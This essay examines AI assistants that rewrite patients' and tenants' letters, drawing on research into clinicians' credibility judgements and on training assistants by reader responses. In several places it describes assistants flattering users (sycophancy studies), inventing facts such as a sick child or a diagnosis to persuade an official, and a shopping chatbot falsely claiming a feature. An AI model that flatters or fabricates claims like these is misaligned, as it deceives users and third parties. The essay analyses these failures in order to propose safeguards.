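Some patients feel they have to work at being believed. For *It is hard work behaving as a credible patient*, Werner and Malterud (2003) interviewed 10 women in Norway with chronic muscle pain. The women described trying hard to make their symptoms seem real and physical to a doctor. They tried not to seem too strong or too weak, too healthy or too sick, and worried about seeming too smart or too disorganised. They experimented with how assertive to be, when to give in and how to look.

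Ten interviews with patients suggest why clinical vocabulary from an AI assistant might not help, though they can't show how often doctors disbelieve people. An assistant can easily make a message sound more educated, but it can't predict at what point a particular doctor will start to find a patient too clever.

Dramatic wording carries a different risk, because it can lead doctors to suspect a psychological cause. *"Brave Men" and "Emotional Women"* (2018), a review of research on gender and chronic pain, describes how doctors typically attribute pain to psychological causes when a patient is also distressed, and do so even more if the patient talks about the distress. This is much like Carel and Kidd's vicious circle. Anxiety can cause breathlessness, so a careful doctor who reads about "constant fear" in the tenant's inflated letter has to consider anxiety as a cause, even though the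 assistant invented the fear.

### Disbelief in the medical notes

Doctors rarely tell patients that they don't believe them, but their notes sometimes reveal it. For *Testimonial Injustice: Linguistic Bias in the Medical Records of Black Patients and Women* (2021), Mary Catherine Beach and colleagues looked for three signs of disbelief in 9,251 notes by 165 doctors at a US clinic:

- quotation marks, as in a patient who had a "reaction" to a medication
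- words that suggest doubt, such as "claims" or "insists"
- sentences that report the patient's symptoms as hearsay.

Notes about Black patients had 48% higher odds of containing at least one quotation than notes about white patients, and 25% higher odds of containing a doubting word. Hearsay phrasing was also more common in notes about Black patients. Notes about women had 22% higher odds of containing a quotation than notes about men, but didn't differ in doubting words or hearsay phrasing.

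These signs are ambiguous. A doctor who writes "gets out of breath on the stairs" in quotation marks may doubt the patient or may want to keep the exact words, which would be better for the tenant. *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility* (Beach, Harrigian and colleagues, 2025) therefore left out quotations and hearsay and searched about 13 million notes for a narrower set of terms. These included "claims", "insists" and "poor historian", doctors' term for a patient who can't give a reliable account of their own medical history.

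Only 0.82% of the notes contained a term that undermined the patient's credibility. The odds of such a term were 29% higher for Black patients than for white patients after adjustment for age, insurance, mental illness and other factors. The odds of a supportive term, such as "good historian", were 18% lower for Black patients. Beach and colleagues think these explicit terms are a small part of a larger problem. Neither study can show how a patient's wording affects a doctor, because the researchers had only the notes and didn't know what the patients had said or whether it was true.

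One result gives some support for polishing. Doctors used terms that cast doubt on the patient's honesty less often in notes about Hispanic patients than in notes about white patients, but the odds that they used terms casting doubt on the patient's ability to give a good history were 20% higher. They may have had trouble following the Hispanic patients rather than suspected them of lying. A clear edit with the dates in order might lead doctors to describe fewer patients as "poor historians", although nobody has tested this.

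An unsupported diagnosis might do the opposite. A doctor who can't find it in the records could easily write that the tenant "claims to have chronic respiratory disease". That would describe the letter fairly, but the next doctor to open the file would read the note before meeting the tenant.

### Patients who have asked a chatbot

Doctors now see many patients who have consulted an AI. In a poll of 1,343 US adults in early 2026, KFF (2026) found that 32% had used AI for health information or advice in the past year. Of those who had asked about their physical health, 58% followed up with a doctor or other health professional. About one in five users said the cost of seeing a professional was a major reason they asked AI. The poll didn't measure how many people have a chatbot write to their doctor.

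AI seems to help some patients speak up. In research by West Health and Gallup, cited in Physicians Practice's *7 ways to handle the patient who brought AI to the visit* (2026), 46% of recent users said AI had made them more confident about asking a health professional questions.

Some doctors find patients' use of AI exasperating. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Patients are checking physicians against AI, causing frustration*, Jason Goldman, an internist in Florida, describes patients who respond to his recommendations by saying they will ask AI. "Then why are you here?" he wonders. He has also seen patients use chatbot conversations to justify stopping cholesterol medication. In *Your Patient Already Asked ChatGPT*, from St Emlyn's, a doctor describes a man with chest pain who was sure he was having a heart attack because ChatGPT had said so. A heart tracing and a blood test showed no sign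 of one, but he took any reassurance as incompetence or dismissiveness.

In these complaints, the doctors object to patients who are certain of something that is wrong, or who trust a chatbot over their doctor. They hardly mention vocabulary, but wording can also convey certainty. Jason Liebowitz, a rheumatologist at Columbia University, says in Rossillo's *Paging 'Dr. ChatGPT'* (2026) that ChatGPT's answers tend to sound "very authoritative and objective". A patient who pastes such an answer into a message may sound much surer than they are.

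Other doctors are more welcoming. Robert Shpiner, of the University of California, Los Angeles, admits in Patient Care Online's *Rethinking the Physician Response to Patient AI Use* (2026) that his first reaction to patients who used Google was "I'm the doctor, not you." He now treats a patient's searches as part of their history. Somebody who asks about brain cancer after every headache may have lost a parent young, and a doctor who learns this can deal with the fear as well as the headache. An article from the Alberta Medical Association describes how, "in an ideal world", patients would arrive with organised timelines of their symptoms and specific questions.

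These are all individual opinions, and journalists writing about doctors' frustration naturally quote doctors who feel it. But the opinions match the old survey fairly well. It also found that most doctors were content to discuss a patient's research and that a minority felt challenged.

A doctor who feels challenged may also give in, acting on the patient's words without believing them. In *Consulting "Dr. Google"* (2025), 65% of the doctors interviewed practised what the researchers call defensive medicine, which includes ordering unnecessary tests to satisfy patients and avoid conflict. Such tests can cause patients worry and expense and lead to further tests.

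### A study that had no doctors in it

In *It feels like a slap in the face*, a 2026 article for the technology site TechRadar, Udinmwen told readers never to fact-check their doctor with ChatGPT. The study the article covered didn't involve doctors.

*Offended by the algorithm* (Spassova and Palmeira, 2026) examines how professional advisers react when a client also consults AI. The study consisted of four role-play experiments, each with roughly 180 to 300 people, according to *Using AI to verify human advice could damage your professional relationships* (Setionago, 2026). Participants in the first experiment had real experience of giving advice, while those in the other three were ordinary adults who imagined working in fields such as travel, finance or nutrition.

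In the travel experiment, participants imagined spending an hour helping a client plan a trip to North America, who then booked it through somebody else. According to Monash University's *Revealed*, half the participants learned that the client had used another travel agent, and half that the client had used an AI travel agent. When the client returned months later, those who had lost the earlier booking to an AI were less willing to spend time on the client.

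The travel experiment is a poor guide to medicine, because a patient who asks ChatGPT about a cough hasn't taken an hour of free work and then given the business to a competitor. But Spassova and Palmeira found the same reaction when clients used AI only for background information. They think advisers feel insulted at being put in the same category as a machine they consider far inferior. Doctors, who train for about a decade, could well feel this too, though they could also be more used to second opinions than travel agents are. The study can't show which matters more.

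Spassova advises clients not to tell advisers, for now, that they consulted AI. Withholding this from a doctor could be dangerous. Heedeok Han, a kidney specialist at Columbia, told Rossillo about a woman with symptoms of low sodium who gave ChatGPT a list of her medications. It recommended stopping one of them, and she stopped it without asking him. Her sodium had stabilised by her next appointment, but if she had not told him why, he might have misread the improvement or prescribed the drug again.

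The tenant has less to lose by admitting to help with the wording. Admitting it may reduce goodwill a little, as disclosing AI help did in the workplace experiments, but the doctor would not have to search for whoever diagnosed the chronic respiratory disease.

### When a term saves time

Borrowed clinical wording was more useful in a case that Kumara Raja Sundar, a family doctor, describes in *When Patients Arrive With Answers*, a 2025 essay in the medical journal JAMA. A patient with dizziness, who had been using ChatGPT, told him that it felt more like presyncope than vertigo and suggested a tilt table test. Presyncope is the feeling of being about to faint, and the test involves tipping a patient upright while staff monitor their heart rate and blood pressure.

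"Presyncope" (feeling about to faint) is a better word than "dizzy" if it's accurate, because it could save the doctor several questions. People say "dizzy" when they feel faint, when the room seems to spin and when they are unsteady on their feet. Faintness makes a doctor think of blood pressure and the heart, while spinning suggests the inner ear.

Patients often aren't sure which kind of dizziness they have. In *Imprecision in Patient Reports of Dizziness Symptom Quality* (2007), David Newman-Toker and colleagues asked emergency patients to choose the description that fitted best, then asked again a few minutes later. About half chose a different one. Their answers about how long the dizziness lasted and what set it off were more consistent. A chatbot that turns "I go dizzy" into "presyncope" may therefore make a patient's guess look precise to the doctor. "I go dizzy for a few seconds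 when I stand up" is safer, and the patient can add the medical term after it.

Some clinical terms are worth including. If a doctor diagnosed the tenant with asthma at age nine, "asthma" belongs in the first line of the message. So do the names of any medicines. These terms aren't pseudo-clinical, because they come from someone who examined the tenant or from the label on the box.

### What the stairs tell a doctor

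The tenant's case shows that a doctor loses information when a diagnosis replaces a symptom. Doctors often begin by asking when symptoms started and how long they have lasted. These questions were one of the four main types of first question in *Opening Up History-Taking* (2026), a study of 198 video-recorded consultations.

| What the doctor needs | The tenant's own words | The inflated edit |
|---|---|---|
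| Onset | New ("I never used to"), but with no date | "Chronic", which suggests years |
| Trigger | The stairs | Nothing |
| Severity | Out of breath after climbing them | "Persistent", which suggests that it never stops |
| Pattern | Worst in the mornings | Nothing |
| Relief | Better during four days at the sister's | Nothing |

British doctors grade breathlessness on the Medical Research Council scale, which runs from breathlessness only with strenuous exercise to breathlessness while getting dressed. A doctor can start to place the tenant on this scale from "out of breath on the stairs", but not from "persistent dyspnoea".

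The days at the sister's matter for a similar reason. Under British asthma guidance, doctors who suspect a patient's work is the cause should ask whether the symptoms improve on days off and on holiday. The tenant has answered the same sort of question about the flat without being asked. Four days is a short time, and the tenant might have felt better at Christmas for some other reason, but the improvement gives the doctor something to follow up.

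"Chronic" may be the most harmful word in the message. New breathlessness can be a sign of something serious, such as a heart problem or a blood clot in the lung. A receptionist who reads "chronic respiratory disease" may assume the surgery already knows about it and offer the tenant only a routine review in three weeks.

The tenant's own draft also leaves something out, because it gives a date for the wet wall but none for the breathlessness. A good assistant would ask when the breathlessness began. In *I invented a headache to test AI*, Bobby Dubois, a doctor, reports testing ChatGPT with two invented complaints, a severe headache and a hand hurt by a sledgehammer. It gave him lists of suggestions but never asked how either problem had started. This was one doctor's informal test, and other assistants may behave differently. But an assistant that rewrites a message without asking about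 missing details leaves them out, and fluent prose makes the omission harder to notice.

A clear edit for the doctor could be very short:

> I've started getting out of breath on the stairs, which I never used to. Mornings are worst. I was better when I stayed at my sister's for four days at Christmas. My bedroom wall has been wet since about the second week of November and has gone mouldy. It might be that, but I don't know.

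The tenant would only have to add when the breathlessness began. "Exertional dyspnoea with morning predominance" is shorter, but the doctor would have to ask what sort of exertion brings it on.

### An experiment with clinicians

None of the research on printouts, candidate diagnoses, credibility or medical notes tested rewritten text. Most of it concerns spoken consultations, and much of it is older than ChatGPT. There is fairly good evidence that doctors dislike feeling challenged and that a suggested diagnosis can change how they respond, but applying these findings to AI-polished messages is an inference.

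Research on AI and patients' messages has mostly looked at clinicians' replies. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026) found 35 studies in which language models drafted these replies. There doesn't seem to be a published experiment on how clinicians judge messages that AI has rewritten for patients.

The closest evidence is about recognising AI text. *Automating Responses to Patient Portal Messages Using Generative AI* (Kaur, Budko and colleagues, 2025) compared replies from a GPT model with replies from real doctors. The 49 health professionals who judged them correctly identified 73% of the AI replies but only 50% of the doctors' replies, according to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*. If clinicians fail to recognise half of what other clinicians write, they will presumably also suspect AI in some messages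 that patients wrote entirely themselves.

A useful experiment would separate clinical vocabulary from unsupported diagnosis, since the inflated edit contains both. Researchers could take old messages from patients whose illness doctors later identified, remove anything that revealed who the patients were, and write four versions of each:

| | No diagnosis | Unsupported diagnosis added |
|---|---|---|
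| Plain words | "I get out of breath on the stairs" | "I get out of breath on the stairs. I have chronic respiratory disease" |
| Clinical words | "I have dyspnoea on climbing stairs" | "I have dyspnoea on climbing stairs due to chronic respiratory disease" |

All four versions of a message would keep the same dates, triggers and patterns. The readers should be GPs and the nurses who sort incoming messages, and each should see only one version of any message. If 100 of them read eight messages each, they would make 400 judgements of plain wording and 400 of clinical wording, about as many per group as in the complaints experiment. The same 800 judgements would also test the effect of the diagnosis. Testing whether a diagnosis does more damage in clinical wording than in plain wording would take about four times as many judgements.

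The clinicians would decide how soon to see the patient and write down their first question. They would also say what they thought the patient wanted, how accurate the account seemed and whether they felt challenged. The researchers could then compare the decisions with what was actually wrong with each patient.

The researchers could ask clinicians directly how far they believe the account. Some will be too polite to answer honestly, but asking would take far less work than having them also write a short note and counting words such as "claims" and "insists". Those words are rare. If 0.82% of notes normally contain a term that undermines the patient, the researchers would need about 2,800 notes for each version to have a good chance of noticing that a rewrite had doubled the rate.

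A second stage could send actors to doctors who had agreed to unannounced visits. Each actor would open with one of the four versions, or with a fifth that gave the diagnosis without the details, and would then answer questions in ordinary language. If most doctors asked about the mornings and the nights away from home, a missing detail would add a minute or so to the appointment. If they instead spent the appointment on whether the tenant really had a lung disease, they could miss the right diagnosis.

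## Should assistants be trained on how the final reader responds?

A tenant who asks an assistant for a stronger letter judges the draft immediately. The council officer who decides the complaint sees the letter days later, and the company that built the assistant rarely learns what the officer thought. Developers therefore train assistants mostly on immediate judgements like the tenant's. They could try to train on judgements like the officer's instead, but an assistant might then learn to win officers over dishonestly.

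### How a mild taste becomes a habit

In preference training, developers often use people's choices between pairs of answers to build a reward model, a separate model that scores answers. They then train the assistant to write answers that score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before. The strength of the penalty is usually called β (beta).

Training an assistant on raters' choices can turn a slight preference into a near-constant habit. Suppose raters choose an inflated letter over a clear one 60% of the time, or odds of 1.5 to 1. In the standard mathematical treatment, training that reaches its optimum multiplies the assistant's odds of writing the inflated letter by 1.5 to the power of 1/β, where β sets how strongly training keeps the assistant close to its original behavior. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the multiplier is 1.5 to the power of 10, or about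 58. An assistant that used to write each kind of letter half the time would now write the inflated one 98% of the time. Real training stops short of this optimum and includes other methods, but it still makes inflated letters more likely.

The 60% figure is invented and may be too high, since people in the pilot for the US complaint experiments cared more about clarity than assertiveness. But people who ask for clarity in advance might still pick the grander of two finished drafts, and the reward model can also give higher scores to jargon that the human raters don't prefer.

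### Assistants that take the user's side

Researchers call an assistant sycophantic if it agrees with users or flatters them more than the facts justify. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had voted that all of these posters were in the wrong, but on average the models told them they weren't at fault in 51% of cases.

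In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI that either took their side or didn't. Those with the agreeable AI were about 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers about 9% higher for quality, so an assistant trained on those ratings would learn to take the user's side.

The agreeable AI also mentioned the other person, and how things might look to them, less often. That omission could matter to a complaint even when the complainant is entirely in the right. The council's records probably show that a man visited on 21 November and dealt with the mould, so the officer may think the job is finished. An assistant that considered the officer's view would make sure the letter explained that the mould was back within a week. One that only sympathised might go straight to "wilful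 negligence". (This is an inference from quarrels between people who know each other, and nobody in the study wrote to a council.)

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) studies a situation closer to the tenant's. For the study, 198 people wrote two complaint emails each, one to a shop that had sent the wrong, cheaper headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. They typed a draft, got feedback on it from GPT-5.4-mini at least twice, and then revised it. The model had instructions to put accuracy before agreement in one group, to be gently supportive in another, and to agree with almost everything in a third. In the fourth group, it had no extra instructions.

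Across this study and another, in which 200 people discussed policy questions, participants found the accuracy-first assistant less respectful and less satisfying than the others. But the final emails were of similar quality in all four groups, so users' ratings didn't indicate which assistant helped them write a better complaint. Franker feedback didn't detectably improve the emails. A language model graded them with the scoring guide for an English test, so the study can't show whether they would have got the shop to send the right headphones.

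### Four drafts and three targets

An assistant could aim for a high rating from the user, a useful response from the final reader, or fidelity to what the person said. These targets favour different drafts of the tenant's letter. Besides the tenant's own words, the clear edit and the inflated edit, imagine a fourth draft that exaggerates in exactly the style a repairs officer likes:

> I am asking the council to find out where the water in my back bedroom wall is coming from. The wall has been wet since about the second week of November and has gone mouldy. I rang repairs on 14 November. A man came on 21 November and wiped the mould off, but it was back in a week. I rang again on 6 January and nobody has rung back. My son sleeps in that room. He now gets out of breath on the stairs, and our doctor says the mould is causing it.

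The letter is plain, orderly and full of dates, but its last three claims are false. The tenant sleeps in that room and has the breathing trouble, and no doctor has given an opinion. An officer who prioritizes households with sick children would probably move this letter up the list.

The ratings and the chances of action in the table are invented. The fidelity score is the share of factual claims in each draft that the tenant made and would stand behind. It is 7 out of 10 for the exaggerated draft and roughly 3 out of 10 for the inflated one.

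| Draft | Tenant's rating (out of 10) | Chance that the council acts | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own words | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| Clear edit | 7 | 65% | 100% |
| Inflated edit | 9 | 45% | 30% |
| Exaggerated for the officer | 6 | 80% | 70% |

An assistant that aims for a high rating from the tenant picks the inflated edit, while one that aims for action by the council picks the exaggerated draft. An assistant that must reject any draft with a fidelity below 100%, and then choose the one most likely to get action, picks the clear edit. The inflated edit's 45% chance of getting action may well be too low, given how well complaints probably written with AI did with American financial companies, but raising it to 70% would not change any of these choices.

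The minimum, or floor, rules out any draft with too little fidelity, however likely that draft is to get action. Simply adding fidelity to the score would let a more effective draft make up for being less faithful. If the score is the percentage chance of action plus 0.4 points for each point of fidelity, the exaggerated draft gets 80 + 28 = 108 and the clear edit gets 65 + 40 = 105, so the assistant invents a sick child. The exaggerated draft wins at any weight below 0.5. A higher weight would fix this example, but a more effective lie could still win.

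A minimum percentage score works poorly for longer letters, because a letter with 50 true claims and one invented doctor still scores 98%. A stricter rule would reject any draft that adds a date, diagnosis, cause or accusation. The score also doesn't count omissions, so a draft that leaves out the four days at the sister's could still get 100%. The assistant would need a separate check for omissions, and the tenant is the best person to judge whether they matter.

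### Asking case handlers

Developers already pay people to compare drafts, and they could pay case handlers to do the same. Asking which letter is better would encourage handlers to reward prose they like, so it would be more useful to ask what the complainant wants, what the handler would do next and what the handler would still need to find out.

With closed cases, developers could go further and reward drafts for leaving the reader with accurate beliefs, rather than just for being believed. Suppose a handler reads a draft and puts the chance that a doctor has blamed the mould at 90%. If the case file shows that no doctor has, a common scoring rule squares the error and gives a penalty of 0.81. A draft that keeps the complainant's "might be the mould, I don't know" might leave the handler at 10%, for a penalty of 0.01. The exaggerated draft would score much worse, even if it were the most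 likely to get somebody sent round.

Bharadwaj and colleagues had a model rewrite answers to change one feature at a time, for example by replacing technical terms with everyday ones. This could help with the comparisons, because handlers could compare two versions of a complaint that differ only in the word "dyspnoea". The team also made vague answers more precise with an instruction to go into more depth. That instruction would be dangerous here, because the model could invent details that only the tenant knows.

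The cost is manageable for an AI company. For each task, *RLHS* used 11,000 comparisons from a language model. Case handlers would need 550 hours to make that many at three minutes each. An ombudsman with a backlog couldn't spare those hours without payment, though, and handlers who volunteered might be unusually fond of technology.

### Simulated readers

A language model could play the officer for much less money. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) suggests that how developers build the simulator matters. People preferred an assistant trained with a simulator that had learned to imitate users over the original assistant in 58.1% of comparisons. The figure fell to 50.6%, about what chance would produce, when the assistant had trained with a model that merely played the part of a user. An assistant may therefore learn very little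 from training with a model that has only been told "you are a council repairs officer", and a simulator that has learned from officers' real replies looks more promising. However, the study simulated users, and officials might be harder or easier to imitate.

*Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) describes an assistant that predicts how the user will reply to a draft and revises the draft before showing it. During training, the assistant compares its prediction with the user's actual reply. A simulated user supplies replies to the drafts the assistant discarded.

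The same method could predict the officer's reply. The officer might respond to the inflated edit by asking "Which repair was this?" and "Who diagnosed the disease?" An assistant trained only to satisfy the officer could make up a doctor to answer the second question. It should instead ask the tenant, who would say that nobody had diagnosed it, and then remove the disease from the complaint.

Simulated readers may also accept claims too readily. A simulated officer that can't check repair records or phone anyone might reward invented facts, as the AI systems in Priest's study did.

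### Judging the letter with hindsight

*RLHS* examines a similar problem in a chatbot that helps people shop. A customer might want a television with 8K resolution, but only the chatbot can see the features of the three products available. If customers rate the chatbot before they find out what they have bought, it can get a good rating by falsely claiming that a television has 8K, as one model trained on immediate ratings did.

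The remedy is to show evaluators the outcome of the chatbot's advice before they rate it. Letting real people buy bad televisions would be slow and would harm them, so a model simulates the purchase and its result. The simulated result depends on the product's actual features, not on the chatbot's description, so overselling the product doesn't raise the chatbot's rating.

In a test with 200 people, a chatbot trained this way did much better than one trained on immediate ratings.

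| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning whether the product was suitable (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A decision scored −1 if the product lacked the required feature and 0 if the person bought nothing. For a suitable product, the score depended on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable one. The immediate ratings were almost identical, so a developer looking only at those would have seen no reason to prefer the honest chatbot. The result is strong, although the models were small and the people were pretending to shop.

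The letter is supposed to change what the council does, whereas nothing the chatbot writes can change the television's resolution. If evaluators learn only that the council sent somebody, they will favor the exaggerated draft even with hindsight. Suppose that draft has an 80% chance of getting a visit, falling to 20% if an officer checks with the doctor, and the clear edit has a 65% chance. The exaggerated draft still gets more visits as long as officers check fewer than one such letter in four, and busy officers probably check far fewer.

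The evaluator therefore needs to know facts that the letter cannot change, such as where the water came from and what the doctor found. These would take months to emerge in real cases, but a simulation could set them at the start. The assistant would see only the tenant's account, a simulated officer would read the draft, and a simulated surveyor and doctor would report from the case file. The evaluator would then see every invented fact, including those a real council would never have noticed. Nobody seems to have tried this for complaints.

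### What the developers' own rules imply

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of the Model Spec, the company's rules for how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage in which the company criticises a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and warns against one that "privately decides" what someone really wants. The model should instead consider how users might respond to facts they have overlooked, help them think, and leave the decision to them.

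That fits the tenant, whose immediate request is a stronger letter and whose deeper goal is a dry wall. An assistant that follows the Spec could point out that the officer will need the date of the repair visit, while still writing the rest of the letter.

The Spec requires the model to be truthful about what it knows and does and what it is unsure of, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). It also covers care for "the circumstances of those affected", presumably including the officer and perhaps the other tenants in the queue. But the update drops most of the detailed style rules so that style can adapt to what people prefer. For a letter, "people" could mean the tenant, who may like "utmost gravity", or the officer, who probably doesn't. The Spec does prohibit the model from guessing what users want to hear and saying that, as Constantin's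 *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" these rules.

Anthropic treats its constitution, the equivalent document for its model Claude, as "the final authority" on Claude's behaviour, and gives "balancing honesty with compassion" as an example of a difficult trade-off. Under the January 2026 text, Claude should consider the aims behind a user's immediate request. Its standards for a good professional include not deceiving third parties on a user's behalf, but it doesn't treat persuasive writing that a user asks for as lying. On a natural reading, Claude could help the tenant write forcefully but shouldn't invent a lung disease to persuade the council.

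These rules support a fidelity floor. They don't settle how much an assistant should care about the officer's reaction once the letter is honest.

### Would it teach assistants to manipulate officials?

The most serious objection to training on readers' responses is that it teaches assistants to persuade, which is easier if they don't have to be truthful. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) gives good reason to worry about this. El and Zou had two small models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts for a simulated audience, then trained each model on the versions that most of the audience preferred. The models were explicitly instructed to stay truthful.

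Harmful behaviour, such as misrepresenting a product or spreading disinformation, increased in nine of ten cases. The most striking rise was in one model's social media posts, where the share with disinformation went from 1.66% to 4.79%. In sales pitches, the increases were small in absolute terms. The share that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to as much as 2.60% for the model Llama, and from 0.91% to as much as 1.43% for Qwen, even though Qwen's pitches had barely become more popular. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's pitches to the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons.

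These models trained on just 1,024 products, seeing each one once. A company would train for much longer. On the other hand, customers in the experiment could not check the pitches, and the models were told not to make false claims but were not penalized for them in training.

A fidelity floor would supply that penalty, but a person or a program has to check each draft against the tenant's account, and checkers make mistakes. Suppose an assistant writes 16 drafts of every complaint, one draft in ten contains an invented fact, and the checker misses a fifth of those drafts. Then only 2% of all drafts contain an invented fact that the checker misses, but the chance that at least one of the 16 does is 1 − 0.98¹⁶, or about 28%. If the simulated officer responds better to invented facts, the assistant will tend to choose that draft, and more than one tenant in four could end up with a false letter.

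A checklist like the one in Kaliutau's study would catch some of these errors. Having the assistant make fewer changes might help more, since a checker with only three altered sentences to compare is less likely to miss an error.

Even a perfect fact-check would miss some manipulation. A letter can be true in every sentence and still leave out that the tenant refused to let a plumber in. Solicitors write letters like that every day, and officers know that a complaint gives one side. But an assistant can write them for millions of people at no cost, which is a reason to train assistants to give the reader accurate beliefs as well as to win a favourable decision.

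### Readers who are prejudiced

If complaint handlers believe people less for writing in dialect or mentioning a mental illness, an assistant trained on their reactions will learn to remove both, because letters without them do better. This would happen even if the assistant had no prior bias against dialect. The result would resemble what Dotson calls testimonial smothering, in which speakers leave out what they expect their audience to misunderstand or dismiss, except that the assistant would make the cuts and the person might never know.

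Polishing a complaint this way may be worth it for one tenant with a wet wall. Somebody who needs a repair this winter can't wait for the council to become fairer, and an assistant would be high-handed to withhold a version that works. But the harm builds up across thousands of letters, because officers rarely see the wording they are prejudiced against. The prejudice then goes unnoticed, and anyone who still writes that way seems odder than before.

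Developers could reduce the effect of handlers' prejudice by having several handlers judge the same letter under different names. If a handler's opinion changes with the name, the developer should ignore that opinion. Developers could also reward accuracy and discount the reactions of handlers who get a case wrong, for example by disbelieving a true account because of its dialect. Neither measure would catch a prejudice that nearly all the handlers share and that the case files also reflect.

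A sensible default would be to correct spelling mistakes, which few people want to keep, and to leave personal facts and turns of phrase alone. If the assistant thinks mentioning an illness could count against the tenant, it should say so and let the tenant choose whether to include it.

### The user who wants an angry letter

Some people would rather tell the council how it feels to wait three months for a call back than send the most effective letter. An assistant trained on officers' responses might keep toning down what they write, which would put the officer's comfort before the user's wishes.

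If the tenant is furious, a calm letter slightly misrepresents them, and "I am sick of being ignored" is more faithful. "Wilful negligence" is different because it is a claim about what the council's staff intended, which the tenant doesn't know. So an assistant can write as angrily as the tenant likes without adding factual claims of its own.

OpenAI uses nearly this example in the Model Spec. The model can mention that a user might later regret an angry email, but it shouldn't treat that guess as the user's decision. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have obvious answers and don't help with difficult cases. The angry email is a fairly easy case if the user will feel silly in the morning, but it is harder if the anger is deserved and the user would send the email again, yet also wants the wall fixed. The model could serve both wishes by mentioning once that the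 officer may need the dates near the top, then writing the angry letter with the dates in it.

### Letters that all sound the same

AI assistants already make people's writing more alike. Training them all on what officers respond to could make complaints even more alike, because every tenant would get whichever opening worked best last year. Officers might then stop reading openings, or suspect that an advice company had sent all the complaints.

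Some sameness does no harm. A complaint form already puts everybody's dates in the same box, and nobody thinks the complainants are less sincere for it. Sameness does harm when letters share the phrases and details that ought to be personal. If forty tenants write that they "never used to" get out of breath on the stairs, an officer can no longer learn anything about the fortieth from that phrase.

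Ratings are usually collected one letter at a time, which would keep a handler from noticing that the letters resemble each other. Developers could instead give handlers 30 letters from the same assistant and ask them a day later which tenant had said what. Letters that handlers mixed up would score badly, even if each had scored well alone.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

A council may take months to fix a wall, and the assistant's developer won't hear about the repair. Even if the developer did, one repair would be little evidence that the assistant had helped, since the council might have sent somebody anyway.

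To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 50% to 55%, a developer would need about 1,600 outcomes for each style of letter. If one user in 20 reports back, that means about 32,000 letters in each style. The users who report back also won't be typical, because someone who has lost is more likely to return for help with an appeal.

Some signs of whether a letter worked come sooner. An office may write back within days to ask what the complaint is about, which is a fairly clear failure. Many users would presumably paste that reply into the same assistant, so a developer could learn from it with their permission. The US regulator's complaints database is another source, but an assistant trained on it would learn how to get money out of a bank, which isn't the same as helping an ombudsman find the truth.

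This objection is strong against training on final outcomes alone, but much weaker against training on whether handlers understand a draft, which developers could measure in an afternoon. Training on understanding is also safer. An assistant trained on which drafts get results can gain from inventing a doctor in a complaint, but it has little to gain from this if it is trained on which faithful drafts handlers understand correctly.

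### Lighter measures

Developers could make several changes without collecting any readers' responses, and most need only new instructions to the assistant.

| Measure | What it would fix in the tenant's inflated letter | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ask who will read the letter | Legal threats in a message to a doctor | An exaggeration that suits that reader |
| Keep the person's phrases | "Persistent dyspnoea" | A muddled order |
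| Show a plain version first | The drama | A user who immediately asks for a stronger one |
| List every claim that the person didn't make | The invented disease | A deleted date |
| Ask about gaps | The missing date when the breathlessness began | Anything the tenant doesn't know |

Having the assistant ask who will read the letter is the easiest option, and it would stop the assistant from sending a doctor a demand that belongs in a letter to the council. By itself it may not help much, because the assistant still has to know what doctors want. Western Australia's suggested prompt shows that the institutions can supply some of that knowledge.

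Asking for the person's phrases to be kept helped a little in van Nuenen's experiment. In *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026) give a more principled reason to keep them, arguing that AI systems should recognise that users have knowledge of their own and avoid pushing it aside. For the tenant, that includes knowing what the stairs are like, which the assistant doesn't know.

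Karnatak and colleagues also think users should be able to inspect, question and correct what a system gives them. Their framework is for professionals who rely on AI, and they offer it as a set of principles, not a tested design. For a complaint, it would support putting a short list under the draft, with items such as "You didn't mention a diagnosis. I've added one. Is it right?" A tenant might skim past "chronic respiratory disease" in a fluent paragraph but would probably notice it in the list. Better still, the assistant could ask before adding the diagnosis.

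An assistant can also react as a reader instead of rewriting. *Writor*, a writing tool described in *From Crafting Text to Crafting Thought* (2026), phrases some of its criticism this way, with words such as "As a reader, I feel". The tenant might see "As a reader, I can't tell when you first got out of breath" and add the date in their own words. This protects fidelity better than any rewrite, but it leaves the writing to someone who may have come to the assistant because they find writing hard. Participants tried the tool on samples such as student essays and cover letters, or on their own writing. Naveed and Fain's results also give reason for caution, since people liked the feedback from their accuracy-first assistant less and wrote no better with it.

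Showing a plain version first seems the best of these options for somebody who struggles with writing. The tenant gets a finished letter straight away and can still ask for a stronger one. They would then have two drafts to compare and could see that the dates were missing from the second. Developers could test this cheaply by showing half of their users the plain version first, then comparing how many in each half ended up with a letter containing a claim they had never made.
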